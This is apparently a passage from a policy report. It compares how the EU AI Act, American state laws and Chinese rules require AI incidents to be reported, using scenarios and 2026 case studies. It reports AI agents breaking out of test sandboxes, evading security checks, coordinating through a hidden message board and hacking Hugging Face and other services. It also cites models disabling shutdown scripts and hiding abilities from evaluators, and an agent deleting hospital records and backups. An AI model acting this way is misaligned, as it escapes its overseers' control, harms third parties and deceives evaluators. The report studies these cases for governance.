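artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and this is formally correct, since the amendments did not postpone Article 73 itself. They postponed the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Until then, there are no systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and so nothing for Article 73 to cover. Hennis likewise concludes that the duty for models is in force and the one for high-risk systems is not.

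Many systems will stay outside the duty for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The preamble to the amending law extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A company could start selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without having to report serious incidents, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares firms from redesigning old products, but authorities may learn less about incidents involving those products than about incidents involving newer ones.

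The duty for models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When another law applies instead

Many companies already report incidents under other EU laws, and the Act is designed to avoid duplicate reports. If a provider of a system in one of the eight areas is subject to an equivalent reporting law, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same reduced duty applies to AI in medical devices, which have their own reporting system and deadlines.

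Article 73 sets its shortest deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure, but the draft guidance would require providers of AI for electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission reasons that infrastructure operators already report disruptions under two other laws. One of them, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Under the draft, a provider would not have to report a blackout caused by its AI system under Article 73, but it would have to report a system that systematically cut off power to poor districts first, which is one of the draft's examples.

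The Commission's interpretation goes further than the Act's wording, which reduces the duty only for providers that are subject to an equivalent law. NIS2 applies to the electricity company, but perhaps not to the firm that sold it the software. If the interpretation stands, a cybersecurity authority will receive the report of the blackout, but an AI regulator may not learn that software caused it unless the electricity company also reports as a deployer.

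Providers of AI in lifts and toys may have to report the same incident twice, once under the AI Act and once under the law for that product. Article 73 does not apply to AI components of cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules. In 2026 legislators exempted machinery from Article 73 too, and the Commission must add matching requirements, including on incident reports, to the machinery rules by August 2028. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents under the *Cyber Resilience Act*.

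### Research and military use

The Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report what an unreleased model did during an internal test. That argument is weaker if the model escapes the test environment and reaches other people's computers, because the test is then arguably taking place in real-world conditions. This question does not arise under the American federal guidance on control incidents, which covers agents that break their restrictions during tests.

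The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. A company that sells the same model to an army and to hospitals therefore still has to report incidents in the hospitals. But a failure that the army discovers need not reach any AI regulator, even if the hospitals' copies have the same flaw.

### Who sees a report

The authority that receives an Article 73 report is an enforcement body. It must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include withdrawing the system from the market. Article 73 contains no safe harbour for those who report candidly. A provider's lawyers will probably review each report carefully before submission.

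National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they act on it. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, they must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality regulators.

Other member states learn of an incident later. Article 73 does not oblige the Commission to forward each report to them. A national authority must inform them if it evaluates a system, finds that it breaks the Act's rules and considers that the problem extends beyond its own country. This process could take months, and a system can cause serious harm without breaking any rule. The draft guidance has a heading for the Commission's role in informing other member states, but the only text below it is "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

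When a report goes straight to the AI Office, the Office must promptly send the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland made a system that injured someone in Poland, the Irish authority would hear about it, but the Polish authority might not.

None of these provisions entitles other providers to see a report. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, but lets them issue warnings. A competitor with the same flaw in its product would have to learn of it from a warning, a published enforcement decision or the reporting company. General briefings may help a little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, whose members include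 companies and civil society groups, an overview of technological developments that covered incidents.

Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This protects companies, but it could make it harder to compare ten years of reports.

The Act is clearer than the American state laws about sharing information with regulators outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if they have an arrangement with it that guarantees adequate confidentiality. They are not obliged to, and may do so only where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. Without a confidentiality arrangement, a foreign regulator could still receive a warning that left out the confidential details.

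### A death after an emergency call

Suppose that in early 2028 a Portuguese company launches a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency, one of the listed high-risk uses. A faulty update makes the tool underrate certain symptoms. On 1 June a Spanish call centre discovers that a caller died after the tool put her near the end of the queue.

On the draft's reading, the call centre has until 2 June to tell the company, and it must also inform the Spanish authority. The company must report to that authority as soon as it suspects that the tool contributed to the death. Its final deadline is 11 June if the ten days run from the call centre's discovery, and 12 June if they run from when the company heard. The company must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authority before its investigation alters the tool in a way that could obscure the cause.

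Spain then notifies the Commission. Call centres in France that installed the same update will probably hear from the company first, since the French authority is sure to be told only if Spain finds a breach of the rules that extends beyond Spain. A Canadian call centre with the same update would find out only if the company chose to tell it or a regulator issued a warning. If the tool also counted as a medical device, the company would report the death under the device rules instead.

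### An agent that deletes hospital records

Suppose a Dutch firm builds a coding agent on an American developer's general-purpose model, and the agent deletes a hospital group's patient records and every backup. Coding agents are not on the high-risk list, so the Dutch firm does not have to report the incident under Article 73, although it may know more about the failure than anyone else. The hospital group would probably have to report it to a cybersecurity authority under NIS2.

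The American developer has to report to the AI Office. The draft guidance treats patient data that nobody can restore as an irreversible loss, so if the developer has signed the Code, it has two days to report after learning that its model was involved. But the deployer's duty to inform the provider applies only to high-risk systems. Neither the hospital group nor the Dutch firm has to tell the developer anything under the AI Act, so the developer may find out weeks later or never.

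If the hospital group had kept one backup offline and restored the records before any patient came to harm, the disruption would not have been irreversible, and the developer would probably have had nothing to report.

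## Deciding what to report in China

China has required companies to report some failures of generative AI since August 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect. But it has no legal category equivalent to the EU's "serious incident" or California's "critical safety incident". Companies mostly have to work out whether an AI failure falls under rules about cybersecurity or illegal content. By December 2026 the government had apparently not added a general duty to report AI incidents. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster progress on laws about AI research, development, application and oversight, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

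The most detailed rules are the measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in September 2025. They took effect on 1 November 2025.

### Who reports, and what counts as an incident

The duty to report falls on "network operators" that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. According to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from a Chinese law firm, the law defines a network so broadly that companies in almost any industry could qualify. A bank that merely uses an AI model would therefore have to report the model's failures, as in the EU but not under the American state laws. A foreign company with an online service in China would also have to report.

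Operators must also require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to tell them about incidents promptly. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) explains that the operator stays responsible for reporting even if a contractor runs its systems. The measures do not require the operator to tell an AI model's developer that the model failed, even though the developer may be the only company that can fix it.

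A cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human action, a vulnerability, a natural disaster or a defect in software or hardware. Because defects count, an AI agent that wiped a customer database by mistake could cause a reportable incident. A chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself probably would not, because it would leave the systems and data intact.

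Near misses fall outside the definition, since nothing has been harmed.

### How severe an incident has to be

The measures sort incidents into four levels, and operators must report the top three. An incident usually reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's criteria. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the full list, which includes these minimum figures:

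| What happens | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| An important government or news website goes down | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Utilities, transport, medical care or other daily services fail | 30% of a city-level region's population, or 100,000 people | 50% of a city-level region's population | 50% of a province's population, or 10 million people |
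| Personal information leaks | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Attackers alter a website or platform and spread illegal content | 10,000 views | 100,000 views | 1 million views |

For failures of daily services, Morgan Lewis also gives 10 million people as an alternative criterion at the major level. This is probably a mistake, because the level above has the same figure.

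The lowest reportable loss is 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), far below California's $1 billion threshold. But none of the numerical criteria is based on deaths or injuries. An AI error that killed one patient would be reportable only under the final, open-ended criterion, which covers other incidents that pose a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, economic development or the public interest. A company could reasonably doubt that a single death qualifies.

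The measures do not require a report for incidents at the fourth level, "general", but other rules may. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the measures build on duties in existing laws, and that rules for particular industries can apply below these thresholds. For example, the industry ministry has a separate emergency plan for data security incidents, 工业和信息化部's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, with its own definition and four levels. It covers incidents in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, if this harms national security, the public interest or the rights of a person or organisation.

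### Deadlines in hours

The deadlines run from when the operator discovers or learns of the incident, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025). They depend on who the operator is:

- If the incident involves critical infrastructure, the operator has one hour to tell the police and the authority that protects that infrastructure. For the top two levels, that authority then has half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security.
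- Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own department's cyberspace office, which has one hour to pass on incidents at the top two levels to the Cyberspace Administration.
- Everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace administration. It too has one hour to pass on incidents at the top two levels.

Suppose staff at an online shop in Zhejiang discover at 9 a.m. that its AI customer service agent has exposed the personal information of 12 million customers. The shop must report by 1 p.m. If it reports at 1 p.m., the national regulator should know by 2 p.m. New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

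An operator cannot investigate much in four hours, so the first report need only cover the organisation and system involved, when and where the incident happened, its type, level and effects, and what the operator has done about it. The operator adds the suspected cause, how the incident is likely to develop and any clues for investigators as they become available.

A final report is due within 30 days after the operator finishes dealing with the incident. It covers the cause, the response, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections and the lessons. This is much fuller than an American state report, but the people writing it have a reason to be guarded because they must state who was responsible.

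The Cyberspace Administration gave its reasons for the reporting rules in an official question-and-answer article, 网信中国's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). It said that prompt reports help the authorities contain the damage, and that the Cybersecurity Law already required reports without giving the details. It also cited similar duties in the United States, the EU, Australia and India. Zhong Lun quotes Yan Hanbing, an engineer at the national cyber emergency response centre, who pointed to persistent attacks on key Chinese institutions and frequent data breaches. These reasons explain the short deadlines, because a thorough report two weeks later is of little use if the main purpose is to stop an ongoing attack.

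The government did relax its original plan. A draft from December 2023 would have given every operator only one hour.

### Penalties and leniency

An operator may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. This possible leniency gives operators some reason to be candid, but less than a safe harbour would, because the authorities decide case by case. An operator that took poor precautions might get no leniency even if it reported honestly. If late, missing or false reporting leads to serious harm, the operator and the people responsible face heavier penalties.

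There is little evidence of how officials apply any of this to AI. A July 2025 draft penalty scale from the Beijing police (北京市公安局) offers one clue about enforcement in general. It put ordinary operators' failures to meet their cybersecurity duties, including incident reporting, in the mildest of three bands. The police could give a warning first and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000) if it refused to correct the problem or if harm resulted. The amended Cybersecurity Law has since raised the maximum to 10 million yuan for the gravest consequences. Zhong Lun adds that a breach involving personal information could bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. These are the fines the rules allow, and they aren't evidence of how often companies have paid them.

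### Duties written for AI

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to make two kinds of report. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop its system from generating or spreading it, remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or in some other way, and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal with the service must act against the user, keep records and report the misuse to the authorities.

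Neither duty has a severity threshold or a deadline in hours. Read literally, the first could require a provider to report a single illegal answer from a chatbot. Providers of services with millions of users probably don't report every such answer, but there appear to be no public figures on what they do report. The first duty also covers only illegal content, so dangerous medical advice would count only if the authorities considered it illegal, for example as false and harmful information.

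The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and tools that an organisation does not offer to the public, so they do not cover an agent that a company uses only internally.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI explicitly since January 2026. Its Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, Cowhig (2026) translates an article in which the law professor Zou Xuegeng says legislators treated AI neither simply as a danger to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. The passage Zou quotes from the law sets duties for the state but does not require companies to report anything.

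The government's AI safety framework describes AI failures in much more detail. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already proposed that developers and service providers help set up a way to report and share information about AI risks and threats. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response that keeps AI under human control.

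Framework 3.0 also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators and, to improve their test scores, broke out of isolated environments and intruded into real systems. The last case closely resembles what the American agencies call a control incident. TC260 attributes its examples to reports from the industry. Chinese officials clearly know about such failures, and they seem to have learned of them through public disclosure, without any formal exchange of incident reports.

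The framework is not binding. In an interview for the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A developer that did not report a breakout would not break the law by ignoring the framework, but it might do worse in an inspection.

Chinese officials have so far paid more visible attention to testing AI than to collecting reports of its failures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a benchmark that a research centre under the industry ministry is building to cover 31 safety risks.

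### What China's rules catch and miss

| Event | China | American state laws | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI scheduling system fails and disrupts transport for 100,000 people for an afternoon | Report within four hours, or one if it is critical infrastructure | Below the threshold | Not reportable, because the disruption is reversible |
| An agent deletes a retailer's order records, and the retailer loses 6 million yuan | Report within four hours | Below the threshold | Unclear whether lost records count as property |
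| A public chatbot produces banned political content | Report promptly | Not covered | Not covered |
| A recruitment tool excludes thousands of women | No clear duty | Not covered | Reportable for new systems from December 2027 |
| A tool that ranks emergency calls contributes to one death | No clear duty | Not covered | Reportable for new systems from December 2027 |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | No clear duty | Reportable | Not reportable |

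China's rules are the strictest of the three for disruption, moderate financial losses and forbidden speech. They are weaker on injuries to individuals and on discrimination, except where other rules apply, such as those for medical devices or vehicles. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU and the United States, because their general cybersecurity laws may also require reporting the transport failure.

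An agent's escape from a test environment is harder to classify. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into another company in China, the victim would have to report the intrusion if the damage reached a threshold. The developer would have no obvious duty to report under the incident measures if its own systems were unharmed, although it would have the best evidence of why the agent escaped. The American federal guidance recommends this kind of report but does not require it.

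### Telling foreigners about a flaw

China also has rules for flaws that have not harmed anyone yet. Since September 2021, companies that make software or hardware have had to report security vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. This rule is stricter in one way than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities only when attackers are exploiting them. Chinese authorities may therefore learn of some hazards earlier than EU authorities do.

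The same regulations bar people who find or collect vulnerabilities from giving undisclosed ones to foreign organisations or individuals, except the company that provides the product. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in an American coding agent could tell its developer, but not the US cybersecurity agency or a German company that used the agent. Once the flaw was public, the restriction would no longer apply.

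It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. A weakness that lets a hidden instruction extract private data from an agent looks like a security vulnerability. A model's tendency to delete files by mistake may not count as one, and a researcher who believed it didn't could discuss it more freely.

The restriction matters most for open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Framework 3.0 warns that no one can update every copy of such a model. Suppose a hospital in Brazil runs a Chinese open-source model, and a Chinese researcher finds a way to make it reveal patient records. The researcher may tell the developer, which must report the flaw to the ministry and inform users who might be affected. But the developer might not know that the hospital uses the model, and the researcher could not warn the hospital privately before the flaw became public.

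The government's treatment of Alibaba shows that companies have to be careful even when they are allowed to contact foreigners. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintained it, which the regulations permitted. The next month the industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The two-day deadline may not have applied, since the software was not Alibaba's own product. Other companies probably concluded that they should tell Beijing first whether or not the deadline applies.

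### Sending incident data to a foreign authority

The Data Security Law, also in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious. The law does not define "law enforcement body", but the Chinese term can include regulators that impose administrative penalties. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so it may well count, but a purely scientific institute probably would not.

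This law restricts only sharing with authorities. A Chinese developer could normally send a foreign customer an explanation of a failure, unless it contained data subject to other export controls, such as "important data" or personal information. But the activity logs that investigators most need are likely to contain such data.

State secrecy law is less predictable. It covers secrets in economic and social development and in science and technology as well as defence, and it forbids people to send documents containing state secrets abroad without approval. The incident measures require a separate procedure for cases that involve state secrets, according to China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. An earlier draft of the severity guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, listed the loss of state secrets among its criteria, but the final version mentions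 "core data" instead. If an AI system caused a blackout, the grid company might not know at first whether its account of the failure was secret, so its safest choice would be to tell no one abroad.

Chen Yixin's article explains why a security official would want such limits. He warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather sensitive Chinese data, and that some Chinese users leak data by entering it into foreign AI products. He also said AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. This last argument has some force, because a detailed report of an unfixed flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. It is much weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw, or when the failure was an accident that an attacker could not reproduce.

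The same officials say they want international cooperation. Framework 3.0 supports exchanges through the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a system centred on the United Nations. These positions are compatible if governments decide what information crosses the border. China already takes part in international air accident inquiries on those terms, and in September 2026 it agreed with the United States on a channel for AI incidents.

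### What the public can read

The incident measures do not require the authorities to publish reports, or even anonymised annual summaries like those the American state laws provide for. The government's publications tend to concern enforcement. In June 2025, for example, the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. These totals show how active the regulator was, but engineers cannot use them to find out why any of the products failed.

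Companies inside China may hear more about incidents. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that industry bodies could publish collections of cases and pass incident notices and other shareable knowledge to users and security firms. His remarks describe what these bodies can contribute and are not evidence that they already circulate many AI cases.

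Information about AI incidents therefore flows more easily into China than out of it. When Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026 that its models had used US government systems without authorisation, Chinese state television covered both the incidents and Washington's demand for immediate reporting (刘, 2026, *特朗普政府要求AI公司在发生安全事件后立即上报*). A Chinese developer could check its own agents for the same behaviour the next morning. American developers have few comparable accounts from China to learn from, and they can't tell whether that is because Chinese agents fail less often.

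## Reporting one incident in several jurisdictions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without any human telling them to. OpenAI then had to decide whom to notify under reporting duties that were less than a year old and that nobody had yet applied to a similar event.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products, in a closed environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past these limits, used an internal system as a message board and searched the internet for answers to their test. The search led them to Hugging Face, which they attacked from 10 July. An internal research model that OpenAI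 never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, played a smaller part.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. People first assumed that one or two agents were responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, later found that roughly 700 had attacked the platform directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

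OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The security team rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know the board existed. The agents had rebuilt the message board by 8 July.

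### Who heard about the breach, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company could not identify the model behind the attack.

OpenAI's security team received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July the company told Hugging Face and published its first account, describing its findings as preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). By then the public had known for five days about an attack by an AI agent, but not whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI also informed the maker of the internal software that the agents had exploited,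 and said it would notify the other online services where the agents had used people's accounts.

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their separate incidents before these became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so it must have told the Commission within about a day.

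California did not require a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, who said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was injured, and nobody has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. The closest category in the state's law is a model's deception of its developer, except in tests designed to elicit deception. A lawyer could have argued that this category applied, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, and a test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to elicit deception. But evading a check is not always deception, and the behaviour must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

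After the event, fifteen other American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. These demands serve accountability more than learning.

The public received much more information than any of these laws would have provided. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI released a full technical report, and METR and Redwood published their own findings.

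### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. If the law did not require the report, a company could keep the next breach to itself.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts internal tests done before a model reaches the market, and the model that did most of the damage was not yet on the market.

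However, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI later confirmed that agents running on Sol had reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A model subject to reporting rules therefore contributed to the breach, even if it was not the main cause. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version of Sol that it did not sell, with reduced safeguards. It is unclear whether that makes a legal difference.

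The Commission told MLex (2026), a legal news service, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. On that view, the Act could cover even the unreleased model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty" and asked the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption.

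Another argument is that the breach turned OpenAI's internal test into testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. OpenAI could respond that it never chose to test anything in the real world. Lagodinsky thinks legislators will have to update the Act if the exemption is that broad.

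Even if the Act covered the models, it required a report only if the breach was a serious incident. The breach did not clearly cause any of the four harms the Act lists, and only the Commission's non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the company had until 25 July, five days after it made the connection, to report such a breach. Its notice was therefore early if it included the information the Code requires.

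Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Sol's involvement, which was a matter of luck, is probably the best argument for a duty to report. If the research model alone had escaped, the damage to Hugging Face could have been much the same, but the case for a compulsory report could have been much weaker.

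### The Commission's requests and possible investigations

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

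OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to Constantin, who relies on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both articles call this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that officials wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales.

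Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission acts on that basis, it could fine OpenAI without deciding whether the company had to report the breach. Other developers would still not know what they must report. They might also conclude that reporting promptly and voluntarily leads to an investigation, although a company that stays silent risks someone else revealing the incident.

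### Incidents that companies reported late or not at all

OpenAI dealt with Hugging Face quickly once it knew what had happened. It was slower in other cases.

In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outside researchers revealed this on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (Maximilian Henning, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

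The article's headline overstates the case by presenting this as a violation of EU rules. In OpenAI's account, no harm occurred. In the researchers' account, there was an attempted attack, but without harm it would be a near miss, which the Act does not cover. Euractiv's suggestion that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly is more convincing, since the breach OpenAI did report appears to be its most serious.

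Thousands of OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They had permission to read the site but found a way to post about 18,000 messages. Outside researchers made this public on 4 September. Three days later, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

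The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence, because he spoke for the body that received the report.

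OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Australian breach. It had emailed a public inbox a month after discovering that an agent had got into a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. It had shared preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack within days. It may have acted faster in that case because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

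Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In such tests, the laboratory's staff may be the first to notice a breakout, but the reporting duties in the EU and the American states fall on the developer. A report could therefore depend on how soon the laboratory tells the developer.

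Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had also hacked three companies during tests. In October it disclosed further cases, including the 20 visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that the police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

The table compares the dates in 2026. Dashes mark dates missing from the accounts named above.

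| Incident | Occurrence | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Notice to authorities | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July; connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | European Commission by 21 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | – | – | No formal EU report by 18 September | 11 September, by outside researchers |
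| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Some weeks before 5 September | – | European Commission by 7 September | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | – | – | A month after discovery | The victim was a government | By late September |
| Google: three companies | – | – | – | – | Nearly two months late, after a journalist's question |
| Anthropic: three companies | – | – | – | European Commission before publication | 30 July |
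| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | – | By October | The victim was a government | October |
| Anthropic: police tip | July | Late September | Early October | The victim was a police force | October |

The two companies lost time at different stages. Anthropic told the police fairly quickly once it had discovered the false tip, while OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before reporting it. A legal deadline of 15 days from discovery would have shortened only OpenAI's delay, and only if the law had covered the incident.

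In four of the eight cases, someone other than the developer brought the incident to light. Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems, outside researchers revealed the RubyGems and wiki incidents, and a journalist's question prompted Google's disclosure. The missing dates are also a problem, because these accounts don't show how long Google knew about Gemini's intrusions or when Anthropic first noticed the visa forms.

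### How Chinese rules might have treated the breach

Suppose OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been Chinese companies operating in China. The following analysis is inferred from the text of the rules, which officials might apply differently.

The victim would have had four hours to report the intrusion if the damage reached a threshold, such as a direct loss of 5 million yuan or a leak of a million people's personal information. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. That access does not clearly meet either threshold, although the cost of rebuilding its systems might have met the one for direct losses.

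The developer might have had to report as well, because the agents harmed its own network. They crashed the shared system, read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The developer's four hours to report would probably have started with the alert on 19 July, or with the crash two weeks before if that alone was severe enough. OpenAI says the incident delayed its research at significant cost, but a Chinese regulator might not treat delayed research as a direct loss.

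China's measures on generative AI and its separate 2023 rules on deepfakes both concern harmful content, and probably neither would have applied to an agent that hacked another company during an internal test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists the deepfake rules.

The clearest reporting duty would have covered the software flaws that the agents discovered. A Chinese company would have had two days after learning of a flaw in its product to report it to the industry ministry. The government might therefore have learned of the flaws without learning how AI agents found them.

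### Whether divided rules held back the lessons

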